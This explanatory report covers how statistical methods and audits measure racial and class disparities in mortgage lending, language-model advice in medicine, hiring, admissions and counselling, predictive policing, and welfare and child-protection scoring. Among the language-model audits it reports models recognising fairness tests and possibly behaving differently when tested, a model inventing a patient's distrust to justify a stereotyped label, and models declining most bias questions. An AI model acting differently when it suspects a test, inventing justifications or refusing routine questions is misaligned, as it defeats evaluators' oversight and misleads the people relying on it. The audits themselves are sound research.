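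### Testing a 77% estimate

In *Decomposing Discrimination*, Rajamanickam (2026) tried to split the racial gap in mortgage refusals into direct and indirect effects, using 89,465 applications from New York State in 2022. Lenders refused 17.0% of Black applicants and 9.5% of White applicants, a gap of 7.5 points. The split uses a sample of 30,000 applications, for which the estimated gap is 7.9 points. The indirect effect, through financial variables, accounts for 6.1 points, or 77% of the gap. The direct effect accounts for the other 1.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 3.6.

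Because nobody can observe the finances a Black applicant would have had as a White person, Rajamanickam replaces them with finances drawn at random from White applicants in similar areas. This avoids one difficulty, but the method still has to estimate how an applicant's chance of refusal would change if their finances changed. The proof that it can do so relies on this equation:

E[Y(a, m) | W = w] = E[Y | A = a, M = m, W = w]

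A is race and W describes the area. The left side is the refusal rate there would be if everyone in areas of type w had race a and finances m. The right side is the refusal rate among people in those areas who actually have that race and those finances. The two are equal only if nothing unmeasured affects both finances and refusals.

Rajamanickam's model includes unmeasured causes of that kind, such as inherited wealth. An applicant whose parents help can make a larger deposit and keep more cash in reserve. If the lender cares about the reserves and the data show only the deposit, the calculation will attribute the effects of both to the deposit. The paper says its method allows for such causes, but the proof fails when they are present.

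The 77% is therefore the share of the gap statistically associated with four recorded variables, not an estimate of how many refusals would disappear if Black applicants' finances improved. Differences in savings could account for some or all of the remaining 1.9 points, so the paper is also wrong to call them a conservative lower bound on direct discrimination.

Another weakness is the credit scores, which the public mortgage data do not include. A notice in the Federal Register (2019) lists credit scores and automated underwriting results among the items the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau planned to withhold. Rajamanickam estimated the scores from the interest rate for approved loans and from the lender's stated reason for refused ones. For refused applicants, the estimated score is therefore partly based on the refusal it is supposed to explain.

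The overall split is close to that of Bhutta and colleagues, who could explain more than three quarters of the Black–White gap. Their figure deserves more weight because they used real credit scores, but it too describes the gap rather than measuring what causes it.

Neither figure means that three quarters of the gap comes from poverty. Rajamanickam attributes 2.4 points of the gap to the ratio of debt payments to income, 1.6 to the estimated credit score, 1.4 to income and 0.7 to the size of the loan relative to the home's value. Income alone accounts for less than a fifth of the gap. Debts and credit scores are related to poverty, but two people with the same income can differ widely in both.

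### Two opposite mistakes

Adjusting for income can hide discrimination that lowered the income. Suppose an employer pays Black workers $45,000 for work that earns their White colleagues $50,000, and a lender refuses everyone who earns less than $48,000. Among applicants with equal incomes, the racial gap is zero. The lender applies the same rule to everyone, but the Black workers are refused mortgages because their employer discriminated against them. Bhutta and colleagues make the same point about their own adjustments. Someone who loses pay or work because of discrimination may fall behind on debts, and a lender will later see only the lower credit score.

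Leaving out wealth can make an effect of class look like an effect of race. Suppose a lender ignores race and refuses anyone without six months of mortgage payments in savings. Among applicants who earn $60,000, 70% of the White applicants and 40% of the Black applicants have that much, so the lender refuses 30% of the White applicants and 60% of the Black applicants. An analyst who compares the two groups by income alone will find a 30-point gap between people who seem equally well off, and may accuse the lender of treating them differently by race, even though it also refuses White applicants who lack the savings.

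This second mistake is a real risk in the United States, where the racial gap is far larger in wealth than in income. Neither Bhutta and colleagues nor Rajamanickam had data on applicants' savings, which would better show how lenders behave. But if past discrimination is one reason Black families have less saved, adjusting for savings would also hide more of that discrimination. No single adjusted figure can avoid both problems, so researchers should report the total gap beside the adjusted one and state whose conduct they are trying to measure. Researchers can isolate differences by socioeconomic status by studying people of one race, as the nearly all-White dementia cohorts allow, but such studies cannot show how much of a racial gap those differences would explain.

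### Can race be a cause?

Some statisticians object to the idea of an "effect of race" because nobody can change a person's race and leave the rest of their life alone, the way a doctor can give or withhold a drug. M(0) is the finances a Black applicant would have had as a White person. It is unclear whether that imaginary person has the same parents, grew up on the same street or went to the same school. Race is connected to all of these, and to a history that began long before the applicant was born. Ou and colleagues conclude that attempts to estimate such an effect are often ill-defined.

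One reply is that researchers can change the race that a decision-maker perceives. CV experiments like Bertrand and Mullainathan's do this by varying the applicant's name, and their results have a clear causal meaning, except that names may also signal class. They measure something close to the direct effect of race, but not the indirect effect through income and wealth, because changing the name on a CV does not change the family's savings.

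In a study of medical spending, Ou and colleagues instead kept each person's race fixed and equalised the groups' circumstances, such as income and insurance. Race is then used only to define the groups. In the earlier example, giving the Black applicants the same mix of strong and weak finances as the White applicants would lower their refusal rate from 16% to 10%. The arithmetic is the same as for the indirect effect, but this approach doesn't require imagining a Black applicant's life as a White person.

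This version is also more useful to a government, which can change people's savings or insurance but not their race. But the problem in Rajamanickam's proof remains. A government that gave Black applicants larger deposits could expect the full drop to 10% only if lenders were responding to the deposits themselves, and not to something else that usually comes with them.

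## How language models respond to signs of race and class

A language model is software that learns from a vast amount of text to predict which words come next. Its developers then train it to answer questions and follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. A hospital can give a model a patient's notes, or an employer can give it a CV, and ask for a recommendation. Because the model reads ordinary text instead of a fixed list of inputs, a name, an address or a turn of phrase can suggest a person's race or income even when both have been deleted from the form.

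Researchers test how language models respond to signs of race and class the way Bertrand and Mullainathan tested employers. They write one case and submit it many times, changing only a name, a dialect, an income or a housing status. These tests are quick and cheap to run on software, so some studies collect more than a million responses.

### What a paired test can show

Suppose a researcher submits each of 1,000 CVs to a language model twice, once with a typically White name and once with a typically Black name, and asks whether to interview the candidate. In 940 pairs, both versions get the same answer. In 40 pairs only the White-named version gets an interview, and in 20 pairs only the Black-named version does. The gap in interview rates is (40 − 20) ÷ 1,000, or 2 percentage points in favour of White names.

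Most of the 940 matching pairs involve candidates so strong or so weak that changing the name would not change the answer. The size of the gap therefore depends on how many borderline candidates the researcher included. Some models also give different answers to the same request, so a careful study repeats a few requests unchanged to measure how much the answers vary by chance.

A paired test can establish that the name or label caused the difference, which is hard to do with real records. But it gives little information about the total gap between groups in a system in use. The hospital algorithm that predicted cost did not receive race as an input, so a paired test that changed only race would have found no difference. A paired test also leaves out the doctor or recruiter who may ignore the recommendation.

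Researchers can instead run models on real people's records and compare how often each group succeeds. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) used this method to compare several language models with a hiring system already in use. The method is closer to what applicants experience, but it cannot easily separate the effect of race from other differences between their CVs.

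A model can be right to change its answer when a patient is described as homeless. Mental illness is more common among homeless people, so a good doctor might ask them about it more often. Judging which answer was right requires a clinical standard as well as a paired test.

### Medical advice

Mahmud Omar and colleagues published the largest medical test of this kind in 2025. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions, and collected more than 1.7 million answers, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*. Half of the cases were real and half were synthetic. TechTarget reported that one version of each case gave no identity for the patient and the other 31 each added one.

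*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (Tzortzatou Nanopoulou, 2026) recounts findings that language models more often directed patients labelled Black or unhoused towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments. The models recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI more often for patients labelled high-income, and often recommended basic tests or none for patients labelled low- or middle-income.

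The scan result is the clearest evidence of unfairness by class, since a patient's income does not affect what a scan would show. The results for Black and unhoused patients are harder to interpret, because extra care can be helpful or unnecessary. Newer models have replaced all nine that the team tested.

In a smaller study, *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025) asked ten unnamed models four questions about 100 invented cases of patients with digestive complaints. Each case had one version that gave the patient no identity label and 33 that gave one. The odds that the models recommended a mental health assessment were 1.49 times as high for patients labelled low-income and 1.48 times as high for those labelled unemployed. An increase of that size would raise a 10% chance to about 14%, or a 50% chance to about 60%.

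Unhoused patients of every race had significantly higher odds, and for those who were Black the odds were 1.63 times as high. In discussing the mental health results, Levartovsky and colleagues single out low socioeconomic status and transgender identity, not race. The study did not compare the ten models with one another, so one or two could account for much of the effect.

*Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* used Omar and colleagues' method and found similar differences in OpenEvidence, a system that bases its answers on medical literature. Tens of thousands of American doctors use it every day. Its advice on triage, tests and treatment was consistent across 20 labels, but it flagged many marginalised groups for mental health screening between three and ten times as often as patients with no label. Medical guidelines are probably more specific about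 how to treat a broken wrist than about when to ask a patient with one about depression, so the label may have more influence on screening.

Models built outside the United States also respond to income. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models on clinical tasks and found that income, insurance status, sex and ethnicity were among the main sources of bias.

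### Do models favour richer or poorer people?

Studies of class disagree about the direction of the bias, partly because they ask the models such different questions.

In *SocioEval*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) directly asked 13 models to choose between social classes. One question asks which of two people, such as a working-class and an upper-class person, should get a client-facing job based on first impressions of their clothing. Each model answered 240 questions, and two researchers judged whether each answer was biased. The share of biased answers ranged from 0.42% (one answer) for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 33.75% for Mistral Small. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 scored between 5% and 7%. Newer versions have since replaced the Claude and OpenAI models.

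These rates do not show which class the models preferred, and they depend heavily on how often a model declined to choose. Anthropic's models refused to answer more than 80% of the questions, which left few chances for a biased answer. Kumar and colleagues conclude that bias is greatest between distant classes, but they report a higher rate for the neighbouring upper and upper-middle classes (18.9%) than for the upper and working classes (10.6%). The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, a security vendor with a commercial interest in showing that models need testing.

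A college might ask a language model to read applications. In *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* (2025), Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues created 30,000 fictitious applicants whose grades, test scores and family circumstances were related much as they are in real American data. They asked four small open models (Qwen 2, Mistral 7B v0.3, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, all now superseded) to admit or reject these applicants at 60 colleges. The applicants differed in several ways at once and the researchers adjusted for academic performance afterwards, so this was not a strict paired test.

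The models favoured poorer applicants. Those eligible for a fee waiver, which depends on low family income, had 1.9 to 5.9 times the odds of admission of other applicants when the models were not given the college's exact acceptance rate. When Gemma 2 was given the rate, it admitted 27% of the strongest applicants from the lowest fifth by socioeconomic status to the most selective colleges. That was more than four times its rate for equally strong applicants from the highest fifth.

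The models favoured applicants who plainly stated hardship, but less direct signs of class had a small effect in the other direction. Each step up to the next richer fifth of postcodes raised the odds of admission by 3% to 8%, and private school applicants had a slight advantage.

Colleges may want models to favour applicants who have overcome hardship, since many colleges deliberately consider an applicant's circumstances. Nghiem and colleagues object more to the models marking down strong applicants without hardship, which admissions guidelines do not support. The paper's abstract says that asking the models to explain their decisions amplified the preference for poorer applicants, but the odds ratios for fee waivers and for being the first in the family to attend college generally shrank.

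*Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in school counselling. Six models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5-nano, Grok 4.1 Fast, a Gemini Flash model and two DeepSeek models) answered questions about students on a four-point scale. When given almost no information about a student except a label, they rated low-income students' prospects after graduation 0.59 points lower than an unlabelled student's, and affluent students' prospects 0.39 points higher.

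The two studies may conflict less than they appear to. An admissions decision is partly a judgement about who deserves a place, while many of the counselling questions call for a prediction, such as whether a student will enter a service job or a professional career. A model could predict worse outcomes for poorer students and still favour them in admissions.

Adamczyk and colleagues also varied how much information the models received. When the description contained only a label, the average effect was 0.31 points for class and 0.15 for race. Adding ordinary grades and attendance figures reduced these effects to 0.08 and 0.06, respectively.

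Bias varied greatly between models. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since superseded, showed a statistically significant overall difference for only one of the 14 labels, "working-class". Grok 4.1 Fast showed the widest gap between rich and poor. DeepSeek's reasoning model remained strongly biased even when given grades and attendance.

### Dialect

Many Black Americans speak African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues had language models judge people who wrote in either African American English or standard American English, without mentioning race. The models suggested less prestigious jobs for speakers of African American English and harsher sentences for defendants who used it.

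The same models described African Americans more favourably when race was stated outright. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, note that this contrast was sharpest in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were among the newest models at the time but have long been superseded.

Later work suggests that the bias did not end with those models. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that the bias was larger when a model compared two tweets than when it judged each alone. Naming the dialect increased the bias further, which contradicts the earlier finding that models show less bias when the subject is explicit. The researchers propose training models further until they give both versions of a tweet the same score.

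Haq and Saldías found a different pattern in two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, which refused more requests on sensitive topics when a user said he was Black and fewer when the request imitated African American English. The dialect requests also drew more negative content about politics and religion, so fewer refusals did not simply mean better service. But the dialect test relied on one scripted sentence that the researchers refined using a language model, so it is weak evidence of how models treat real speakers.

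Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, placed each of 8,011 real conversations between people and chatbots before a new question and checked whether the answer varied with the person's background. Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, both older open models, recommended slightly lower starting salaries to non-White users than to White users with the same qualifications. The largest average difference was just over $400. For the same symptoms, both models were also more likely to tell most groups of non-White users to seek medical attention than they were to tell White users.

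Real conversations differ in subject as well as style, and some users may have stated their race, so the cause of these differences is less certain than in a paired test. Most of the Black users in the data were from Africa, so the results provide little evidence about African American English.

### Why a model can pass direct questions

Developers usually train a language model in stages, starting with a huge body of text, some of which links racial groups and social classes with particular traits. People later rate the model's answers, and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. Raters mark down openly prejudiced answers, so the model learns to refuse or object when a question is plainly about prejudice. This later training may not remove the earlier links, which can still affect answers to questions about other things, such as which of two patients will take their medicine.

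Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, measured those links in ten models, including ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, two DeepSeek models and six sizes of Qwen3. They gave each model a list of favourable and unfavourable words and told it to assign each word to one of two groups. The score is

bias = (share of favourable words given to the advantaged group) + (share of unfavourable words given to the other group) − 1

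If a model assigns 8 of 10 favourable words to White patients and 9 of 10 unfavourable words to Black patients, its score is 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7. An even split scores 0, and the maximum is 1. The average score was 0.61 for race and 0.56 for socioeconomic status. ChatGPT-4o scored 0.997 on a test that paired White and Black patients with words such as "reliable" and "non-compliant".

The models then had to make decisions. In one example, ChatGPT-4o wrote short profiles of a White patient, John, and a Black patient, Marcus, and had to label one "adherent" and the other "resistant". It labelled John adherent on the grounds that Marcus had expressed distrust, a detail it had made up.

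Strong word associations did not always lead to biased decisions. Across all the tests, 66% of decisions followed the stereotype, compared with 50% expected by chance. For socioeconomic status, the figure was about 56%, despite strong word associations. In the health insurance test, ChatGPT-4o's decisions leaned slightly against the stereotype.

According to the abstract, stronger associations predicted discriminatory decisions, but the study's odds ratios are below 1, which means stronger associations went with fewer such decisions. A high score on a word test is therefore a poor guide to how a model will treat patients. Jia and colleagues suggest that obvious cues may trigger the models' safety training. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

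The form of the question can also affect whether a model looks biased. A model that rates two patients separately can give both the same score. If it has to rank them, a very slight preference is enough to decide the order, and software that always returns the model's most likely answer will turn a 51 to 49 preference into the same ranking every time.

### Hiring audits that disagree

Early tests of language models in hiring often found that the models favoured White applicants. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) cites several in which models ranked candidates with White-sounding names above those with Black-sounding names. Other tests had mixed results. In one, a GPT model gave women higher scores and Black men lower ones.

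The age of the model explains part of the disagreement. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models the same 24,024 pairs of fictitious applicants to real American job postings. The applicants in each pair differed only in name. A positive gap in the table means the model chose White-named applicants more often.

| Model | Released | White minus Black interview rate |
|---|---|---|
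| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | −3.01 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | November 2024 | −0.16 points (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 points (not significant) |

GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names by about as much as human employers did in one large experiment, which found a gap of 2.1 points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and nine significantly favoured Black names. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the nine, favoured them by 0.70 points. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in how developers train models. That is plausible, but the study includes only one model from 2023, which is too few to establish that models of that period generally favoured White applicants.

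A two-point gap in pass rates can become a larger relative disadvantage when it recurs across several screening steps. Suppose each of three steps passes 50% of White-named applicants and 48% of equally qualified Black-named applicants. A Black-named applicant is then 4% less likely than a White-named applicant to pass the first step, and about 12% less likely to pass all three (11.1% compared with 12.5%).

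Other audits from the same period do not show steady progress. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks, who found that adding realistic context to hiring requests produced gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates. Simple instructions to avoid bias did not prevent this. Keita and colleagues also tested five older models themselves, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. Every model estimated higher salaries for men, but racial differences varied from model to model. The CVs in this test also signalled race through memberships and languages, so a model may have been responding to those as experience.

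The way a CV signals race can change how a language model ranks the candidate. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (Wang, Brignac and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which GPT-4 ranked doctors applying for training posts. The model favoured Black and Hispanic candidates in several specialties when the CV stated their race, but much less when only a surname suggested it.

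*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), the most careful audit of recent models, found almost no racial effect. It tested five models on hiring, lending and medical triage: two open models, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3, as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The last three already have successors. The models rated applicants, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked candidates, with only names signalling race. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

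When four applications were identical except for names associated with different races, the models ranked them equally every time. They also ranked applications equally when only a hobby differed, so the result may not reflect racial fairness. When asked what the request was for, the models described the racial comparison as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, without prompting. The equal rankings may therefore not carry over to real requests that don't look like tests.

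Vohra and Ravikiran therefore disguised the comparison by giving the four candidates different qualifications and rotating the names so that each race appeared equally often with strong and weak applications. The models' outputs described these requests as fairness tests only 2% of the time, and still showed no clear racial preference. Being first on the list improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, an effect at least as large as any effect of race the study measured.

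The researchers nearly reported a false result. When they reworded the instructions, applicants with Black names appeared to do much worse, but the Black and White names had been attached to different applications. The difference almost disappeared when they compared results for the same applications.

The evidence of no effect is stronger for hiring than for the other uses. The data rule out a penalty of more than about 0.05 places for Black applicants in the hiring rankings, but do not rule out larger ones in lending and triage. The study also used only 12 basic profiles for each use, and mostly had the models answer without the step-by-step reasoning that an employer might switch on.

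Names also suggest social class, which Vohra and Ravikiran could not separate from race. If a model favoured Black applicants but marked down names that suggested poverty, the two effects could cancel out and the audit would detect neither. Testing for this would require varying race and class independently, much as the gastroenterology study did when it gave the "unhoused" label to patients of every race.

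## When only some people are watched: selective records and feedback

A policing program that uses only the type, place and time of past crimes, and no information about individuals, can still send officers mostly to poor Black neighbourhoods. A crime enters police records only if an officer finds it or someone reports it. If officers have spent more time in some neighbourhoods, the records reflect where they looked as well as where people broke the law.

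Researchers use the term "selective labels" for outcomes recorded only for people whom someone chose to investigate, arrest, treat or lend to. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. A judge who jails a defendant until trial never learns whether that person would have come to court if released, so there is no outcome to train a model on. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the problem as

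Y = Z × Y*

Y* is 1 if the person broke the rule, Z is 1 if someone checked, and Y is what the record shows. A rule-breaker whom nobody checked has Y = 0, the same as someone who followed the rule. Developers can count unchecked people as innocent or leave them out of the training data, and this choice can reverse the result.

Suppose two groups of pedestrians, A and B, have 1,000 people each and carry weapons equally often. Police search 100 people in group A, only on strong suspicion, and find 20 weapons. They search 300 people in group B on weaker suspicion and find 30. If developers train a risk model on everyone and count the unsearched as unarmed, group B looks more dangerous (3% against 2%). If they train it only on people who were searched, group B looks less dangerous (10% against 20%). Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, call this second result "bias reversal". In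 their basic model, the more biased the officers are against a group, the more the algorithm favours it.

### Two districts with the same amount of crime

Programs that predict where crime will happen usually count recorded incidents by place, so a place that nobody patrols looks safe. Suppose two districts, North and South, each have 400 offences a year. The police have 24 patrols and, for no good reason, send 16 to North and 8 to South. Each patrol finds five offences a year, so the records show 80 offences in North and 40 in South. Each year the city retrains its model on the latest records and reassigns the patrols.

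| How the city assigns patrols | Start (North, South) | After first retraining | After second retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the offences that patrols found | 16, 8 | 16, 8 | 16, 8 |
| By moving four patrols to the district with more recorded offences | 16, 8 | 20, 4 | 24, 0 |
| In proportion to the offences that patrols found plus 60 that residents reported in each district | 16, 8 | 14, 10 | 13, 11 |

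The gap stays the same in the first row because the new records always match the old assignment. It grows in the second row until nobody patrols South, and the records then show no crime there. Residents' reports shrink the gap in the third row because they do not depend on where the patrols go.

Reports only help if people in both districts are equally willing to make them. If North's residents reported 80 offences and South's reported 40, the patrols would stay at 16 and 8 indefinitely. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá in which districts that reported less crime got fewer predicted hot spots, whatever their actual crime rate. Patrols can also shrink the gap by preventing offences, since fewer crimes in North would mean fewer records there the next year.

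A small real difference in crime can grow into a large difference in policing. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues proved this in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), using an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each district. Each day an officer draws a ball to decide where to go, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour if the visit uncovers a crime. If visits uncover a crime 10% of the time in one district and 11% in the other, the officer eventually goes only to the second. The proportional rule in the first row of the table has the same flaw. At those rates, each retraining would multiply the ratio of patrols by 1.1, so an even split would become about 11 to 1 after 25 rounds.

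If the crime rates are equal, the urn settles on a random split that depends on the balls it started with. If it starts with 16 red and 8 black balls, the long-run share of red averages two thirds, and collecting more data does not move that average towards a half.

Ensign and colleagues also applied the urn model to estimates of drug use in two areas of Oakland, California. The area with more estimated drug use should have received 57% of the patrols. When the model counted only crimes that officers discovered, that area ended up with all of them. When residents' reports have equal weight, the paper's formula gives about 60%, which is much closer. But this assumes that residents of both areas report crime equally reliably.

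The researchers correct the data by discarding a larger share of the records of discovered crimes from places that police visit more. In the example of North and South, two thirds of the patrols go to North, so the city would discard two thirds of North's 80 records and one third of South's 40. That leaves about 27 in each district, which correctly shows equal crime. The correction worked in simulations, but it requires police to record whether an officer discovered each crime or a resident reported it.

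### Drug crime in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), the best-known study of this problem, Kristian Lum and William Isaac compared Oakland's police records with estimates of drug use from a national health survey. The estimates suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but two largely non-White, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

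Lum and Isaac then ran a published algorithm from PredPol, a company that sold crime predictions to many American police forces, on the police records. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, although their estimated drug use was similar, and it would also have targeted low-income households disproportionately. Lum and Isaac reported the results for race and income separately, so their study does not show whether Black residents would have faced more policing than equally poor White residents.

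To test for feedback, the researchers added 20% to the crimes recorded wherever the algorithm sent police. Its predictions became more and more concentrated in the places it had already targeted. The 20% was an assumption, and the exercise was hypothetical. Motherboard's *Minority Retort* reported that Oakland's police had turned down predictive policing.

Critics objected that PredPol did not predict drug crime and that it used crime reports rather than arrests. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), Lum and Isaac replied that their data included reports that led to no arrest. They had chosen drug crime because health surveys provided an independent check, and they argued that any unrepresentative records would cause the same problem. Their reply is a good defence of the mechanism, but it does not show how large the effect would be for other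 crimes. Police mostly hear about burglaries from victims, whereas a drug sale may have no witness willing to call them.

### What happened where police used the software

The main evidence that predictive policing did not add to racial disparities comes from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed arrests from the trial. Officers received a map of target areas chosen by an algorithm on some days and by a police analyst on others, without knowing which. The racial mix of arrests did not differ significantly between the two sets of days.

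The trial compared the software with human analysts, who may also have sent too many patrols to some areas. It did not count stops or searches that ended without an arrest. Within the target areas, arrests roughly doubled on the algorithm's days. In the Southwest division, arrests of Black people in those areas rose from 71 to 158, while arrests of White people stayed at six. Brantingham and colleagues attribute the increase to higher crime in the areas the algorithm chose. Arrests per reported crime were unchanged in two divisions and lower in the third. The algorithm predicted burglary, car theft and theft from cars, and the researchers warn that the result may not hold for crimes where police have more discretion. PredPol's founders conducted the research, according to The Markup (2021).

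The Markup analysed 5.9 million PredPol predictions for 38 American cities and counties. They fell most heavily on neighbourhoods with more Black and Latino residents. In 27 of the 38 places, they also fell disproportionately on areas where low-income households lived. The journalists had no independent measure of crime, so they could not show that the predictions were wrong. PredPol's chief executive defended the pattern by arguing that spreading patrols more evenly would take protection away from the neighbourhoods with the most victims. In the 11 police departments that released arrest data, arrest rates in a predicted area were the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime there that day. But the journalists could not tell how often officers followed the predictions.

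*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) came closer to measuring the patrols' effects. In November 2019, police in an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people changed the list of crimes that PredPol used, which changed the areas on officers' maps. The software kept calculating the old target areas without showing them to officers. Jabri could therefore compare places that officers were told to patrol with places of similar predicted risk that they were not told to patrol.

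Serious property and violent crime fell by about 3 incidents per 1,000 target areas per shift, from an average of about 9, and did not seem to move to neighbouring areas. But arrests of White people for serious violent crime fell without a proportional fall in arrests of Black people. Weaker evidence suggested that more Black people were arrested in traffic incidents. These patrols may therefore make poor neighbourhoods safer while placing more of the burden of policing on their Black residents.

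Jabri also found that the direction of feedback depends on the type of crime. When patrols deter robbery and car theft, later records contain fewer of these crimes, which makes the software less likely to send officers back. Calls about gunfire, which the software also used, rose where police patrolled, and that increase would lead the software to send more patrols.

The local pattern of crime and housing also affects feedback. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore under eight settings, comparing PredPol's method with ordinary "hot spots" policing, which sends patrols to areas with many past crimes. Both methods produced feedback. PredPol's method gave Black and White neighbourhoods the most equal shares of police in five of the eight settings. In some settings the extra patrols shifted towards White neighbourhoods, the opposite of the Oakland result. According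 to the paper's abstract, predictive policing amplified bias faster, but measured by share of police, a hot-spots method using one month of data changed fastest in five settings.

### Child welfare in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers who handle reports of suspected child abuse or neglect have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which families to investigate. The tool predicts whether the authorities will take a child into foster care within two years.

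*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) explains that the inputs come partly from families' past contact with public services. A parent who gets addiction treatment through a public programme leaves a record that the county can use, while a parent with the same addiction who pays a private clinic may not. The poorer parent can then receive a higher score for the same problem. Unlike in the credit and asthma studies, poorer families are at a disadvantage here because their records contain more information.

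The label is also selective. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out that an agency observes foster placements only among families it has investigated. The authorities also decide whether to remove the child, so the model partly predicts their future decisions.

Critics argue that the tool builds on a long history of excessive surveillance. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes families who have faced repeated scrutiny and arbitrary decisions, which then become part of the data. It also reports the objection that scoring each family's risk draws attention away from the social conditions that bring poor families to the agency.

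Supporters reply that an agency should not ignore information that could protect a child. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) notes that Allegheny's work included an ethical analysis before the tool's launch and an independent evaluation afterwards. The developers of a similar tool defend using foster care as a label because it is one of the stronger signs of serious concern in an agency's own files. These are reasonable answers to a charge of carelessness, but the records of families who pay privately are still missing.

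Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, found that following the tool alone would have led to more racially unequal decisions than the workers made. The finding held when the county supplied corrected data. The county never let the score decide by itself, so the comparison is with a hypothetical system, but it is still a good reason to keep the workers involved.

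A randomised trial of a similar tool in another county suggests that workers also benefit from having a score. Grimon and Mills (*Better Together?*, 2025) followed 4,681 children whose cases went to teams with or without access to the tool. They measured harm using hospital records, which do not depend on whom the agency investigated and so avoid much of the selective-label problem. Access to the tool reduced hospital admissions for injury by 21% without changing the overall rate of investigation.

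Without the tool, teams investigated Black children much more often than other children with similar risk factors. Teams with the tool investigated significantly fewer Black children with low scores, and the researchers could not detect an offsetting rise in harm. But Black children made up only 4% of the sample, so the study could have missed a modest increase. Grimon and Mills also estimate that following the algorithm alone would have led teams to investigate Hispanic and low-income children disproportionately. Workers using the tool seem to have corrected for this, while the tool helped them investigate fewer low-risk Black children.

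### Welfare investigations in Rotterdam

Rotterdam, in the Netherlands, used a model from 2017 to 2021 to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for breaking benefit rules. The model scored each person using 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood, relationships, financial problems, caseworkers' comments on appearance, and about 20 inputs concerning language. The city investigated the people with the highest scores, an average of 1,000 a year. Some had to show bank statements, and others had investigators search their homes.

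In *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, working for the journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports, obtained the model and its training data. They changed people's characteristics and scored them again, much like the paired tests of language models. When they set everyone's Dutch to poor, 2.2 times as many people crossed the high-risk threshold as when they set it to good. Language is an imperfect sign of ethnicity, but most people with a migrant background on municipal benefits in the Netherlands come from non-Western countries.

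In a simpler comparison of real recipients, those with financial problems were more than twice as likely to be rated high-risk as those without. Everyone in the data had already been on welfare, so the model was distinguishing among poor people by how much difficulty they were in. Parents were also over-represented among the high scores, by a factor of 1.7. When the journalists changed only whether a person had a child, the factor fell to 1.09, so most of the difference came from other characteristics parents tend to share.

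The journalists could not test whether the model made more mistakes about migrants or people in hardship, because the city withheld the labels showing who had broken the rules. These groups' higher scores could partly reflect real differences in how often they broke the rules. But the city's own evaluation found the model only 50% better than choosing people at random. Random checks found some breach in about 21% of cases. If the same rate applied here, a 50% improvement would mean that about 32% of the people the model flagged had broken a rule. The other two thirds would have faced an investigation despite having broken none.

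The training data came from people the city had already investigated, some chosen at random and others because of anonymous tips or campaigns aimed at particular groups. About half were labelled as rule-breakers, a far higher share than in the random checks. Only 52 were under 27, when a representative sample would have included about 880, yet age affected the scores more than any other input.

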